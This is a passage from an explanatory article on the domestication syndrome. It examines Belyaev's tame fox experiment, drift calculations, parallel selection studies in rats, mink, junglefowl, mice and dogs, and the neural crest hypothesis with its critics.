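Quantitative genetics supports Zeder here. Selection acts on existing variation, and correlated responses also draw on it. In *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* (2015), Johnson, Wittgenstein and colleagues, including Trut, infer from the speed of the change that tameness came from variation already present in the founders. Lord's team agrees. Existing variation doesn't rule out Belyaev's selection as the cause of the tameness, so it doesn't rule out selection as the cause of the white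 patches either. The foxes' Canadian history does refute the popular story that the traits arose anew in Siberia.

Under Lord's own test, a trait can qualify by rapidly becoming more common, even if it was not new, so white patches may well pass. In an email to Salon (2023), Lord nevertheless wrote that "all of the traits" had existed in the island population decades earlier. That claim goes further than the 2019 paper, which found no Canadian precedent for earlier maturity and listed the origin of curled tails as unknown.

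Zeder's argument is also limited, because it defends the hypothesis against one objection without providing evidence for it. Trut's team also published a reply, and according to Gleeson and Wilson, the responses defended the experiment's rigour and findings as well as the existence of the syndrome. Lord, Larson and Karlsson (2020) answered both letters in *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al*, subtitled "An Attractive Hypothesis in Need of Evidence".

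### Are the tamer foxes the ones with white patches?

The biggest gap in the evidence is the last column of the table, where every entry is "no data" because nobody had published the comparison. No trait can therefore be said to have failed this test. The gap is frustrating because the institute scored every fox for tameness and kept careful pedigrees.

The comparison would also be less informative now than in 1970, because tameness varies little once most foxes in a line belong to the elite class. An intercross recreates the full range. In one described by Johnson and colleagues, researchers crossed tame foxes with aggressive ones, bred the offspring to each other, and used video to score 536 of the grandchildren on 98 behavioural traits. If white patches and tameness share genes, the friendlier grandchildren should have more white. Lord and colleagues note that the genetic mapping studies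 of these foxes did not address this question, but a similar study of rats did and found no link.

Breeding season is an exception to the lack of data, although Lord's table lists none. Elsewhere, her paper cites an early report from the fox experiment that less fearful foxes bred earlier. A fox that became more fearful with age no longer bred early. Its genes had not changed, so fear itself, or the stress that comes with it, probably delays breeding. Earlier breeding may therefore be a direct result of calmness.

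Curled tails may have a similar explanation. Foxes normally let their tails hang and raise them when excited, and Lord's team notes that reports of "curled tails" can confuse how an animal holds its tail with the shape of its bones. Some of the 9% may have been raising their tails because they were excited to see someone.

The breeders may also have selected for other traits without meaning to. Belyaev designed the experiment to check Darwin's list of traits, so the staff knew which ones would be interesting. Anyone scoring a cub's friendliness could see whether it had a white star. If the staff scored a few cubs with stars slightly too generously each year, they would in effect be selecting directly for white stars.

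### How much could chance explain?

Lord and colleagues also argue that both fox lines are small enough for genetic drift alone to produce large differences between them. They give no calculation, but standard theory allows a rough one. Suppose each line has an effective size (Ne) of 50, which means that it drifts as fast as an idealised population of 50 animals mating at random. After t generations, its expected inbreeding is:

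F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

If nobody selects on a trait, drift moves each line's average up or down with a variance of 2Fh², measured in units of the trait's own variance. Two independent lines double that, so the typical gap between them, in standard deviations (SD) of the trait, is:

√(4Fh²)

After ten generations, the inbreeding coefficient F is 0.096. With a heritability (h²) of 0.36, the typical gap between two lines due to drift is √(4 × 0.096 × 0.36), or about 0.37 SD. Roughly a third of pairs would differ by more than this, and one in twenty by more than about 0.73 SD. Drift accumulates, so after thirty generations the typical gap is 0.61 SD.

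To compare this with the foxes, one can again treat each visible trait as a threshold on a hidden scale. An increase in white patches from 1% to 12% of foxes then corresponds to a shift of 1.15 SD. The same method gives the other gaps, and how often drift alone would produce a gap at least as large in either direction:

| Trait | Gap between lines (SD) | By chance in 10 generations | By chance in 30 generations |
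|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 1.15 | 0.2% | 6% |
| Curled tail | 0.99 | 0.8% | 11% |
| Brown mottling | 0.51 | 17% | 41% |
| Floppy ears | 0.10 | 80% | 88% |

These figures depend on assumptions, especially about effective population size and heritability, which nobody has measured for these traits. A trait that depends on one or two genes can also change more by chance than one that depends on many. Still, the calculation separates the traits fairly clearly. Chance easily accounts for the differences in ears and mottling, but it could account for the white patches and curled tails only if the lines stayed small for a long time.

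The two lines probably drifted less than this. Kistner, Zink and colleagues (2021), in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, report that the breeders periodically brought foxes from other Siberian farms into the tame line to prevent drift. This moves the line's gene frequencies back towards those of the wider farm population. Trut's inbreeding coefficients of 0.02 to 0.07 are also well below the 0.26 that an effective size of 50 would give after thirty generations. If those coefficients captured all the drift in both lines, drift would typically produce a gap of only 0.17 to 0.32 SD, and chance would poorly explain a gap of 1.15 SD.

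But Johnson and colleagues state that the tame population "was maintained as a closed line", and that the aggressive line received farm foxes in the 1990s. Trut's account dates from 1999, so perhaps the breeders brought foxes into the tame line during the early decades and later stopped. Pedigree coefficients also don't include inbreeding from before the records began, and Trut gives them only for the tame line.

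The foxes' genetic diversity doesn't rule out drift as a cause of their other changes. Johnson's team found plenty of diversity in both lines, though less in the tame one. Quinn, in *Genetic patterns of world's farmed, domesticated foxes revealed via historical deep-dive*, reports that the Novosibirsk populations were among the most diverse captive foxes in the Rando study. But a line with an effective population size of 50 keeps about 90% of its diversity after ten generations, so a population can drift substantially and still look diverse.

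Lord's team also points to three founder events, in which a few animals started a new population: the first island farms, the export to Russia, and Belyaev's choice of 130 foxes. Such events can be severe in fur farming. In *That's So Last Season*, Cockerill, Chacón‐Duque and colleagues (2025) found more recent inbreeding and less genetic variation in farmed arctic foxes, a separate species, than in their wild relatives. But the island farms and the export to Russia came before Belyaev's selected and unselected lines separated. They could make all farm foxes differ from wild ones, but they can't directly explain why one farm line has twelve times as many white patches as another.

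The deeper problem is that there was only one tame line, so nobody can check whether a second would have changed in the same way. Genetic drift could explain why the traits all moved towards Darwin's list, because a trait that starts at 1% has almost no room to fall, and nobody would have noticed if it did.

If selection did cause the white patches, their genetic link to tameness could be weak. With the selection intensity and heritabilities used earlier for the hypothetical species, a genetic correlation of just under 0.2 would produce a shift of 1.15 SD in ten generations. A correlation of 0.5 would have produced nearly three times that shift, and most tame foxes would have white patches. Walsh warns that extrapolating over ten generations is unreliable, but a strong link is hard to reconcile with a tame line in which 88% of the foxes have no white patches.

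### The argument over definitions

Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accept some of the points Lord's team made about the foxes' origins, but argue that the team's three tests are too restrictive and exclude traits that nearly all domestic animals share. Like Gleeson and Wilson, they define the syndrome as a pattern, whatever its cause. On that definition, they see good evidence for a small core of shared changes in behaviour, body size, brain size and colour.

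This is a reasonable way to define a syndrome, but it doesn't support Belyaev's explanation, and Wright's team agrees there is little evidence for pleiotropy. Someone could accept everything they say and still doubt that selection for tameness gave the foxes white patches.

Lord, Larson and Karlsson replied in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that even the looser definition has little support, because many studies compare domestic animals with the wrong wild ones. One study of brain size compared domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, which genetic work has since identified as feral descendants of early domestic horses. Another compared alpacas with guanacos, although alpacas descend from vicuñas. Researchers also rarely say how much two populations with the same genetic separation would differ without domestication. Lord's team accepts only tameness as a trait shared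 by all domestic animals, because people use tameness to decide which animals are domestic.

Other biologists split along similar lines. Adam Wilkins, who has proposed an embryological explanation for the syndrome, told The New York Times that Lord's paper was "deeply flawed", and that a syndrome can affect different species in somewhat different ways. Doctors use the word this way, since patients with the same syndrome need not have every symptom. But the looser the set of traits, the harder it is to say which animal would be evidence against the syndrome. Marcelo Sánchez-Villagra, a palaeobiologist, thought the paper had refuted the idea of a universal set of traits, and that people had overestimated the value of the fox experiment.

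### What fox skulls show

Museums hold skulls of wild foxes from the region where the farm foxes originated, so researchers can compare farm and wild skulls, which they can't do for most of the other traits. Kistner and colleagues measured 73 adult skulls: 30 from the selected line, 23 from the unselected line and 20 from wild foxes. Trappers caught nearly all of those 20 wild foxes in eastern Canada between 1894 and 1952, most of them before 1901.

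Earlier claims about the tame foxes' skulls relied largely on a 1991 study by Trut and colleagues. It found that the selected foxes had braincases about 1% smaller than the unselected foxes, and that the selected males had faces about 2% wider than the unselected males. It did not correct for overall size, which can affect shape, and it included no wild foxes.

Kistner's team recorded the position of 29 landmarks on the left half of each skull. A computer then shifted, scaled and rotated each set of points until the sets matched as closely as possible. The differences that remain after this step are differences in shape, and the researchers summarised them as a single distance between the average skulls of each pair of groups:

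| Groups compared | Shape distance |
|---|---|
| Selected and unselected | 0.0145 |
| Selected and wild | 0.0391 |
| Unselected and wild | 0.0351 |

All three distances were statistically significant, but the first was only just significant, since sampling error alone could easily produce a distance of up to 0.013. Both farmed groups were more than twice as far from the wild foxes as from each other.

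The team also measured braincase volume and six lengths and widths. Allowing for skull size, the wild foxes' braincases were about 7% larger than those of either farmed group, and their snouts were about 2% longer. None of these measurements differed significantly between the selected and unselected foxes. If anything, the selected foxes had slightly longer snouts and narrower faces, rather than the shorter snouts and wider faces expected under the domestication syndrome.

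The samples were small, and Kistner's team doesn't know how the institute chose the skulls it supplied. A larger study might find subtle differences between the two farmed lines, but probably not one as large as the gap between farmed and wild foxes. That gap already existed in foxes not selected for tameness under Belyaev's programme.

The cause of the gap is unclear. Kistner and colleagues suggest inbreeding and the small number of founders, but can't rule out accidental selection for docility on the fur farms. If this early selection changed the skull before the experiment began, as a defender of Belyaev could argue, it would be odd that decades of far stronger selection added so little. Diet is another possibility, because food affects skull growth and the wild foxes had to hunt for theirs. Raising cubs of recent wild ancestry on a farm would show how much of the difference appears without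 any genetic change.

These results also show why the choice of comparison group matters. Lord's team points out that Belyaev called his unselected foxes "wild controls". They are the right group for finding out what selection for tameness added after 1959, because they came from the same stock as the tame foxes and lived under similar conditions, but they are a poor guide to wild foxes. A researcher who treated them as wild would wrongly conclude that farming had left the skull almost unchanged, while one who compared tame foxes directly with wild ones would credit selection for tameness with changes that the unselected line shares.

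### Which changes were side effects?

There is good evidence that selection for tameness changed the foxes' stress hormones and early development. The tame foxes differ from unselected ones in both, and the changes continued as selection went on, which is hard to attribute to drift. But these changes are so closely related to fear that they may be part of how a fox becomes tame rather than side effects. The same applies to the increase in serotonin, though there is less published evidence that it grew over the generations.

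Earlier and longer breeding is a plausible side effect of selection for tameness, with the strongest evidence of any visible or reproductive change. Less fearful individuals bred earlier, and reduced stress is a straightforward mechanism. Maturing a month earlier could have the same cause, but nobody has reported whether the tamest foxes mature first. White patches and curled tails are also plausible side effects. Both are much more common in the selected line, and drift would have had to be strong to produce them, but a single tame line isn't enough to rule out chance or a breeder's preference. Tail curling might also depend on a fox's mood.

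There is no good evidence that selection for tameness caused the foxes' famous floppy ears. The difference between the selected and unselected lines is about a quarter of what drift would typically produce in ten generations. The difference in brown mottling is also within the range of chance, and frequencies of shorter legs and misaligned jaws are not available for both lines. In Kistner's measurements, the selected foxes did not have smaller brains or shorter, wider faces than the unselected ones. Selection also did not produce year-round breeding.

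## Do other animals bred for tameness show the same side effects?

There is only one tame line of foxes, so the closest thing to a repeat of Belyaev's experiment is selection for tameness in another species. If his explanation is right, the same traits should change in the same direction each time, whereas chance would produce no common pattern.

Researchers have bred rats, mink and red junglefowl for their response to people. Many of these studies, like some fox studies, have no unselected line for comparison.

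### Rats

In 1972 Belyaev's institute began breeding Norway rats from wild-caught stock in two lines, one tolerant of people and the other aggressive towards them. Researchers test the rats by placing a gloved hand in the cage. In 2005 researchers in Leipzig started their own colonies with rats from the 64th generation. The tame rats let people handle them, while the aggressive rats attacked. This difference persisted when the team swapped young rats between mothers, so maternal care after birth does not explain it.

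The first results resembled those from the foxes. Tame rats had smaller adrenal glands, lower blood sugar and less corticosterone, the rat's main stress hormone, than aggressive rats. But they also had less serotonin in the brain, whereas the tame foxes had more than their controls. Animals bred for tameness therefore do not always have more serotonin.

About a dozen generations later, the difference in stress response had reversed. When Prasolova, Gerbek and colleagues restrained males from the 78th generation, the tame rats had a stronger hormonal response than the aggressive ones (*Effects of prolonged selection for behavior on the stress response*, 2014). The tame males also matured later, whereas tame foxes mature earlier than unselected ones. Yet the two lines differed as much as ever in how they responded to people.

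Prasolova's team also tested rats whose ancestors had lived in captivity for only six or seven generations. These rats had the strongest stress response and matured fastest. The tame line had a weaker stress response, and the aggressive line had the weakest. Selection for tameness cannot explain a weak response in rats bred to attack people, but long captivity might have weakened it in both lines.

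The rats' faces fit the domestication syndrome better. *Facial shape differences between rats selected for tame and aggressive behaviors* (Singh, Albert and colleagues, 2017) compared 48 landmarks on skull scans from 33 tame and 22 aggressive rats. The tame rats had wider, flatter faces and somewhat shorter snouts, even after the researchers adjusted for skull size. Dogs differ from wolves in similar ways. Domestication also often makes male and female skulls more alike in size, but this had not happened in the tame rats, whose males had the largest skulls in the study.

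Singh's team saw a parallel with the foxes, citing earlier reports that tame foxes had shorter, wider snouts. Kistner later compared selected and unselected foxes and did not find this difference. The rat study had no unselected line, so the aggressive rats' faces may have become longer and narrower while the tame rats' faces stayed the same.

### White spots and tameness in the same rats

The tame rats also developed coat colours that the aggressive line lacked, including white spots. On its own, this would seem to repeat the result of the fox experiment. Albert, Carlborg and colleagues (2009, *Genetic architecture of tameness in a rat model of animal domestication*) tested the link between tameness and the other traits by crossing the two lines and breeding from their offspring. They measured more than 700 of the resulting rats and looked for regions of the genome where gene variants were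 associated with differences in tameness, organ weights or coat.

The study found two genomic regions with a significant effect on tameness. A third affected white spotting but had no significant effect on tameness. Rats in the intercross could inherit either trait without the other. The spots probably became common in the tame line through drift, or because someone preferred spotted rats. A small shared effect could have escaped detection, but the study found no sign of the strong link that the popular account of domestication requires.

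The two tameness regions did overlap with regions that affected adrenal gland weight and anxiety, so at least part of the stress system seems to share genetic influences with tameness. This makes the reversal in the 78th generation harder to interpret. Perhaps the gland's size and its response to restraint depend on partly different genes.

Tame and aggressive rats differ in brain gene activity, but these differences overlap little with those between domestic and wild animals of other species. *A Comparison of Brain Gene Expression Levels in Domesticated and Wild Animals* reports 28 genes that differed in activity between tame and aggressive rats. Only one also differed between domestic and wild rabbits, and the overlap with 209 genes associated with domestication in dogs, pigs and rabbits was not statistically significant. *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially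 Expressed Genes* (Chadaeva, Kozhemyakina and colleagues, 2024) lists 112 genes that differed by the 90th generation in at least one of four brain regions, but only seven differed in all four. Two species may well become tame through different genes, so the lack of overlap between species is not surprising, but it gives little support to the idea of a single common route to tameness.

### Mink

Danish researchers selected one line of farmed mink for confident behaviour and another for timid behaviour. In the usual test, someone holds a stick in front of the mink and records whether it sniffs the stick, flees or bites. A mink that investigates counts as confident. The test therefore measures curiosity as well as low fear, and it is little help in predicting whether the mink would enjoy human company.

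The main mink evidence on side effects comes from ordinary farm animals rather than from the two lines. Aarhus University describes a study of 10,480 mink born in 2013 and 2014 at its Foulum research centre. The researchers gave the 2014 mink the stick test and found a high genetic correlation between confidence and fur quality, with more confident animals having better fur. Thirstrup, Villumsen and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Selection for temperament has no negative consequences on important production traits* that farmers could select for confidence without harming the traits they sell.

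A genetic correlation is better evidence of a side effect than a difference between two lines, because it does not depend on what one small line happened to inherit. But good fur is not part of the domestication syndrome, and timid mink might simply do more damage to their coats. The finding suggests that selection for temperament can change other traits, but it does not show that such selection produces white patches or short faces.

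Comparisons between farmed and wild mink are less useful here because farmed mink also live in small cages and have been selected for their fur for generations. Agnvall's study of junglefowl, described below, cites work showing that farmed mink have relatively smaller hearts and spleens than wild ones. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* treats a fearful temperament as one cause of handling stress, but calls for more research on whether selective breeding could substantially reduce it.

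*The welfare of farmed mink Mustela vison in relation to behavioural selection* also raises the concern that animals selected in one production system may adapt poorly to another. It gives the example of laying hens selected in battery cages, which may cope less well in systems with outdoor areas. A line that seems calm in a cage might therefore not be calm elsewhere.

### Red junglefowl

The red junglefowl is the wild ancestor of the chicken. Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden interbred birds from two zoo populations for two generations to increase their genetic variety. They then bred the most fearful birds in one line and the least fearful in another. For a third, unselected line, they let birds with intermediate fear scores mate at random. Each line had about 30 to 40 birds per generation.

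The researchers tested each bird at 12 weeks old, alone in an arena three metres long. A person moved closer in stages over three minutes, then tried to touch the bird. The researchers scored the bird's behaviour from 1 (least fearful) to 5 (most fearful).

Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen (2017), in *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl*, compared the fifth generation with the parental generation from which all three lines descended. The low-fear birds scored well below the parental average. The high-fear birds scored slightly above it, but neither their change nor that of the unselected birds was statistically significant.

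The low-fear birds had become heavier and the high-fear birds lighter, yet the high-fear birds had the heaviest brains, both in grams and as a share of body weight. The main change in brain weight was an increase in the high-fear birds. The low-fear birds' brains did not differ significantly in weight from those of the parental generation, although the paper's title suggests that tameness shrank the brain.

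The same is true of the heart and spleen. These are the average weights as a percentage of body weight:

| Organ | Parental generation | High-fear line | Unselected line | Low-fear line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Spleen | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Liver | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.76 | 1.43 |

Some of the difference between lines arises because the high-fear birds weighed less, so an organ of the same size would make up a larger share of their bodies. The spleen was relatively smaller in tame junglefowl than in fearful ones, but larger in tame rats than in aggressive ones.

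The cerebellum, which helps control movement, took up a larger share of the brain in low-fear birds than in high-fear or unselected birds. Domestic chickens also have a proportionally large cerebellum. But the share in the low-fear line had not changed significantly from the parental level, while in the other two lines it had fallen.

A change in unselected birds must have some cause other than selection on fear. It could be genetic drift, or it could be housing, because adult birds had access to an outdoor aviary only from the fourth generation on. Agnvall's team argues that drift was not a major factor, since the unselected birds' fear scores had not changed. But stable fear scores do not rule out drift in the genes that affect the cerebellum.

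In earlier generations, the low-fear birds also grew larger and laid larger eggs. They were more aggressive than the high-fear birds in a contest for social dominance. Like the snarling fox cubs, they had become less afraid of people but no gentler towards their own kind.

### What happened when researchers crossed the lines

Guerrero‐Bosagna, Pértille and colleagues (2025), in *Selection for Tameness in Red Junglefowl Recapitulates Genetic Loci*, used an intercross to test whether fear and brain size share genetic influences. After eight generations of selection, they took two males and two females from each line and mated high-fear birds with low-fear ones. They paired the offspring at random, then did the same with the next generation. When the crossbred birds produced eggs and sperm, stretches of chromosome from the two lines recombined, so the grandchildren and great-grandchildren of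 the original eight birds carried many different mixtures of the two lines' DNA.

The team tested 159 of these descendants for fear of humans. It also weighed the birds' brains in four parts and compared their DNA at 10,621 markers. If birds with one variant of a marker tend to be more fearful than birds with another, a gene that affects fear probably lies near that marker.

This method identified 14 regions associated with fear of humans. Two met the study's standard for statistical significance, and the other 12 met a weaker standard, under which about one result in ten is expected to be false. Eight clusters contained a fear region close to one that affected the size of the brain or part of it.

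The overlap is probably not just a coincidence. The researchers placed a window of two million DNA letters on either side of each marker and looked for windows that overlapped. The chicken genome has roughly a billion letters, and the study found 31 associations with brain size or composition, many of them at the same places. If those places were scattered at random, only two or three of the 14 fear regions should have a brain region nearby. This rough estimate ignores that genes are spread unevenly along chromosomes, which makes chance overlaps more common.

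An intercross avoids the main problem with comparing lines. Suppose a gene for fear lies on one chromosome and an unrelated gene for brain size on another. In a small line bred for fear, the variant for a large brain might become common by chance, so the fearful birds would have larger brains even though the traits share no genes. Once the lines are crossed, the two chromosomes pass to the chicks independently, so some fearful birds inherit the large-brain variant and others do not, and the two genes map to different places. This kind of chance change, called genetic drift, therefore cannot explain why regions for fear and brain size lie together.

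The intercross could not distinguish pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits, from close linkage, where neighbouring genes are inherited together. In chickens, two genes that lie two million DNA letters apart separate in about 6% of eggs and sperm. The cross included only two rounds of shuffling between the lines' chromosomes, so nearly nine in ten chromosomes would still carry the original pair together. Halving the association would take about 12 generations of interbreeding. Finer mapping in another cross, between junglefowl and domestic chickens, found that neighbouring genes were a more common explanation than a single shared gene.

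The direct comparison between brains and behaviour provides much weaker evidence than the map. None of the brain measurements was significantly correlated with fear of humans. Only the cerebellum showed any relationship with behaviour, in more general tests of fear where chicks explored an empty arena or reacted to flashes of light. Its size explained at most about 3% of the variation (R² = 0.03). Only one of these correlations was statistically significant, and it could easily be a fluke because the researchers tested several brain measurements against several behaviours.

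A sample of about 150 birds would usually reveal a correlation that explained 5% of the variation, so any overall link between brain size and fear of humans is probably weak. That fits the eight clusters, where each fear region explained between 0.1% and 7% of the variation in fear. Some regions may also link fear to a larger brain and others to a smaller one, in which case their effects would partly cancel. Either way, selecting for tameness would not reliably shrink the brain.

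Guerrero‐Bosagna's team also compared its map with an earlier cross between junglefowl and White Leghorns, a domestic egg-laying breed. Thirteen of the 20 brain regions from the earlier cross overlapped with the new clusters. The team takes this as evidence that selecting for tameness acts on the same parts of the genome as domestication did. But the regions are wide, and the team does not know whether the same genes are responsible.

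White Leghorns have larger brains than junglefowl, which also complicates the claim that domestication shrinks brains. Their brains are smaller only in proportion to their much larger bodies. In the Leghorn cross, the variants for larger brains came from the domestic parent and were at different locations from the genes for body weight. The smaller relative brain size of domestic chickens therefore mostly reflects selection for bigger bodies.

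### Mice in a Swiss barn

*A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* (Geiger, Sánchez-Villagra and Lindholm, 2018) describes mice that nobody was trying to tame. In 2002 researchers released 12 wild-caught mice into an empty barn in Switzerland, where the population grew to between 250 and 430. The mice could come and go, but the barn kept out cats, owls and other predators. People checked the nests at least every 10 to 13 days and regularly caught and handled the mice.

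Between 2010 and 2016, the share of adult mice with white patches rose from 2.5% to 5.4%. Some patches had only about eight hairs. Between 2007 and 2016, the heads of 13-day-old pups became shorter, even relative to body weight, although the trend partly reversed in later years. Geiger's team suggests that mice disturbed by people left, while more tolerant ones stayed and bred.

Nobody measured the tameness of these mice, so the central step in this explanation is a guess. On the threshold scale used earlier for the foxes, the increase in white patches is a shift of 0.35 standard deviations. Genetic drift among 50 randomly mating mice would typically produce a shift of about 0.24 standard deviations over the roughly eight generations involved, assuming a heritability of 0.36. A barn population of several hundred mice might drift more slowly, but that depends largely on how many of them bred.

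Protection from predators could also explain the white patches. They make a mouse easier for an owl to see, so they might become more common in a protected barn even if the mice stayed just as wary of people. The same could be true of many domestic animals. Food might also have affected the pups' heads, and Geiger's team does not rule out drift for either trait. The barn mice show how quickly two traits on the syndrome's list can change, but they don't show that tameness caused the changes.

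### Dogs

Dogs offer a different test, because breeders have selected them for many purposes besides tameness. If one mechanism controls several traits, those traits should tend to stay correlated when breeders' aims change. *Behavioural correlations of the domestication syndrome are decoupled in modern dog breeds* (Hansen Wheat, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2019) examined Swedish behaviour-test records for 76,158 dogs of 78 breeds. In these tests, a stranger greets the dog and invites it to play tug of war. The dog also faces sudden and approaching threats, including two people dressed as ghosts.

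The researchers expected sociable dogs to be playful, fearful dogs to be aggressive, and sociable and playful dogs to be less fearful and aggressive. In seven ancient breeds, which are more than 500 years old and show traces of interbreeding with wolves, all these patterns held on average. In 71 modern breeds, sociability still went with playfulness and fear with aggression, but the link between the friendly traits and the fearful or aggressive ones had disappeared. The average correlation between these two groups of traits was −0.09 in ancient breeds and −0.02 in modern ones.

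Even in the ancient breeds, that correlation explains less than 1% of the variation, so the link that modern breeds lost was already very weak. It is also hard to know how well just seven ancient breeds represent early dogs. Still, the results count against any mechanism that forces friendliness, fear and aggression to change together.

In *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs*, Platzer, Gunter and Feuerbacher (2023) looked for a link between coat colouring and stress in 208 dogs in American shelters. They measured cortisol in urine samples taken before, during and after an outing or a week in a foster home. Cortisol did not differ significantly with coat pattern, pigment colour or the amount of white, either in the shelter or away from it.

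This is weak evidence against the syndrome, and the researchers call it preliminary. Only 17 of the dogs had mostly white coats. People have also long bred dogs for their looks, which could have broken a link that existed early in domestication. Still, the study provides no evidence that white coats and low stress go together in today's dogs.

### What recurs across species

No physical side effect has clearly followed selection for tameness in every species. White patches became more common in foxes, rats and barn mice, but of these only the rats have had a published genetic test for a link between the patches and tameness, and it found no link. The evidence for lower stress hormones is stronger, because they appeared in both foxes and rats, and because tameness and adrenal weight were linked to shared gene regions in the rat cross. But the rats' response to restraint later reversed. The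 table compares each tame line with the group named in the cell, except the barn mice, which are compared with earlier generations. Dashes mark gaps in the evidence.

| Species | Stress response | Brain | Coat | Face | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver fox | Lower than in unselected line | No clear difference in braincase size from unselected line | More white patches than in unselected line | No shorter than in unselected line | Earlier maturity than in unselected line; longer season in some |
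| Norway rat | First lower, later higher than in aggressive line | Different gene activity from aggressive line | White spots, but not inherited with tameness | Wider and shorter than in aggressive line | Later male maturity than in aggressive line |
| Mink | – | – | Better fur in more confident farm mink | – | – |
| Red junglefowl | – | Lighter than in high-fear line, but not than in parental generation | – | – | Larger eggs than in high-fear line |
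| House mouse (barn) | – | – | More white patches | Shorter heads in pups | – |

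## What biological mechanism could link tameness to unrelated traits?

The most popular explanation for the side effects of breeding for tameness is a mild shortage of neural crest cells in the embryo. In *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014) proposed that people who breed from calm animals unknowingly select for this shortage, and that it also changes coats, ears, jaws and teeth.

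### The neural crest hypothesis

In an early vertebrate embryo, neural crest cells form along the top of the tube that will become the brain and spinal cord, then travel through the body. They become pigment cells, much of the skull and face, most of each tooth and part of the cartilage in the ears. They also form the nerve clusters of the sympathetic nervous system and the adrenaline-releasing core of the adrenal gland (the adrenal medulla), which both help prepare an animal to fight or flee.

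The argument has four steps:

1. Wild populations already contain many gene variants that slightly reduce the number of neural crest cells reaching their destinations.
2. Animals with more of these variants develop a weaker alarm system, so people frighten them less.
3. Breeders choose the calmest animals, and the variants become more common.
4. With fewer neural crest cells to go round, the coat, ears, jaws and teeth change too.

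An embryo's tissues could end up with too few neural crest cells because the embryo makes too few, because the cells migrate poorly, or because they multiply too little after they arrive. Wilkins and colleagues suspect that poor migration is especially important. They expect dozens of genes to contribute, each with a small effect, since mutations that completely disable a neural crest gene are often fatal. Different species could develop the shortage through different genes, and so end up with different traits.

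The hypothesis could also explain why tame fox cubs become fearful later than other cubs. If their adrenal glands mature slowly, the cubs have more time to meet people before they can have a full fear response.

The link between the alarm system and neural crest cells is less secure than it looks. The best evidence from the foxes is their low cortisol, but cortisol comes from the outer part of the adrenal gland, which does not develop from neural crest cells. Wilkins and colleagues argue that these cells still influence its development, and cite a finding that tame foxes have smaller adrenal glands even before birth. This is plausible, but weaker signals from the pituitary might also produce a small gland without any shortage of neural crest cells.

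### From a migrating cell to a white patch

Pigment cells most clearly show how the shortage would work. Their precursors start along the embryo's back and migrate around its sides in small groups. Those that reach the skin settle there and colour the hair. The paws and the middle of the belly are far from the starting point, so few cells reach them, and those that do arrive late. If too few cells set out, or they travel too slowly, some of these places get none and the hair there grows white.

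Foxes, rats and mink bred for tameness tend to have white patches in outlying places such as the throat, paws and tip of the tail. This pattern is consistent with Trut's report that the precursors of pigment cells migrate late in foxes with a white star. But mutant mice not bred for tameness often have white feet or bellies too. The position of the patches is therefore good evidence about how they develop, but it doesn't explain why they became more common in a tame line.

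Human diseases show that a shortage of neural crest cells can affect several parts of the body at once. Most people with Treacher Collins syndrome have a mutation that depletes the neural crest cells that build the face. They typically have small jaws and malformed ears, and about 60% have missing or misshapen teeth. People with Waardenburg syndrome, which also disrupts neural crest cells, often have a white forelock and hearing loss, and some have an unusually shaped skull.

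In 1996, James Asher and colleagues studied milder changes, closer to those in domestic animals. They used an inbred strain of mice in which a mutation in a neural crest gene, Pax3, causes a white belly patch but no other abnormality. They crossed these mice with another species and bred the offspring back to the original strain. The descendants varied widely in how much white they had, and some had shorter muzzles. This suggests that one variant can change both coat and face, and that other genes affect the result. The experiment supports the last step of the hypothesis, but not the claim that such variants make an animal tame.

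To link tameness to the neural crest, Wilkins and colleagues point to Mowat-Wilson syndrome, a disorder of neural crest development in which people have narrow jaws and reportedly "a happy demeanour with frequent smiling". This is weak evidence because the syndrome also causes intellectual disability and epilepsy, and the gene involved is active in the tissue that becomes the brain as well as in the neural crest.

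Some traits fit the hypothesis poorly. Floppy ears could result from too little cartilage, but Wilkins and colleagues admit that this explanation is partly speculative. They also have no direct explanation for curled tails, which are among the foxes' clearest visible changes. Changes in the breeding season may involve the pineal gland, which helps match breeding to day length. Tame vixens have smaller pineal glands than wild ones, but biologists do not think this gland develops from neural crest cells.

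### Why critics doubt it

Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021), in *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, argued that many of the traits the hypothesis tries to explain are not universal among domestic species. Skulls have changed in many of these species, but not in the same way. Relative to body size, brains have shrunk by 7% in domestic pigeons and by 35% in turkeys. Neural crest cells might explain the few changes that Johnsson and colleagues accept as shared, but that would be much less than explaining Darwin's whole list. Wilkins and colleagues can answer that different variants produce different traits, but the more they rely on this answer, the harder it is to say what set of traits would count against the hypothesis.

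Even traits that recur together across species need not have the same cause. People may have selected for several traits at once, or the traits may depend on linked genes. Genes are often in the same order in different species, so the same linkage could recur across them and look like pleiotropy, where one gene affects several traits.

Johnsson and colleagues also question the genetic evidence. When selection spreads a variant quickly, the DNA around it spreads too, leaving a stretch where the animals are unusually alike. Researchers have found neural crest genes in such stretches in several domestic species, but most of these genes have many other functions. Johnsson and colleagues compare labeling them neural crest genes to calling anything French "Paris-associated". One of the genes identified in rabbits, SOX2, keeps stem cells in the developing brain from maturing too early, and it inhibits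 the formation of neural crest cells. In foxes, the evidence consists of two genes for Wnt proteins, which carry signals that help build nearly every part of the body, and one for a protocadherin, a type of protein that also helps wire the brain.

A variant of a gene with many functions can affect only one of them, for example by changing the gene's activity in a single tissue. To support the neural crest hypothesis, researchers would need to show that the variants favoured in domestic animals reduce the number of neural crest cells and change several traits as a result. Johnsson and colleagues found no such evidence. The timing does not always fit either, since two of the strongest signs of selection in chickens date from long after people domesticated them.

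### What would refute the hypothesis?

Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch published a reply in 2021. As Gleeson and Wilson summarise it, they complained of misrepresentation and pointed to the research their idea had inspired and to the repeated signs of selection on neural crest genes. They also named three findings that would refute the hypothesis:

- Removing neural crest cells from embryos does not produce the expected changes.
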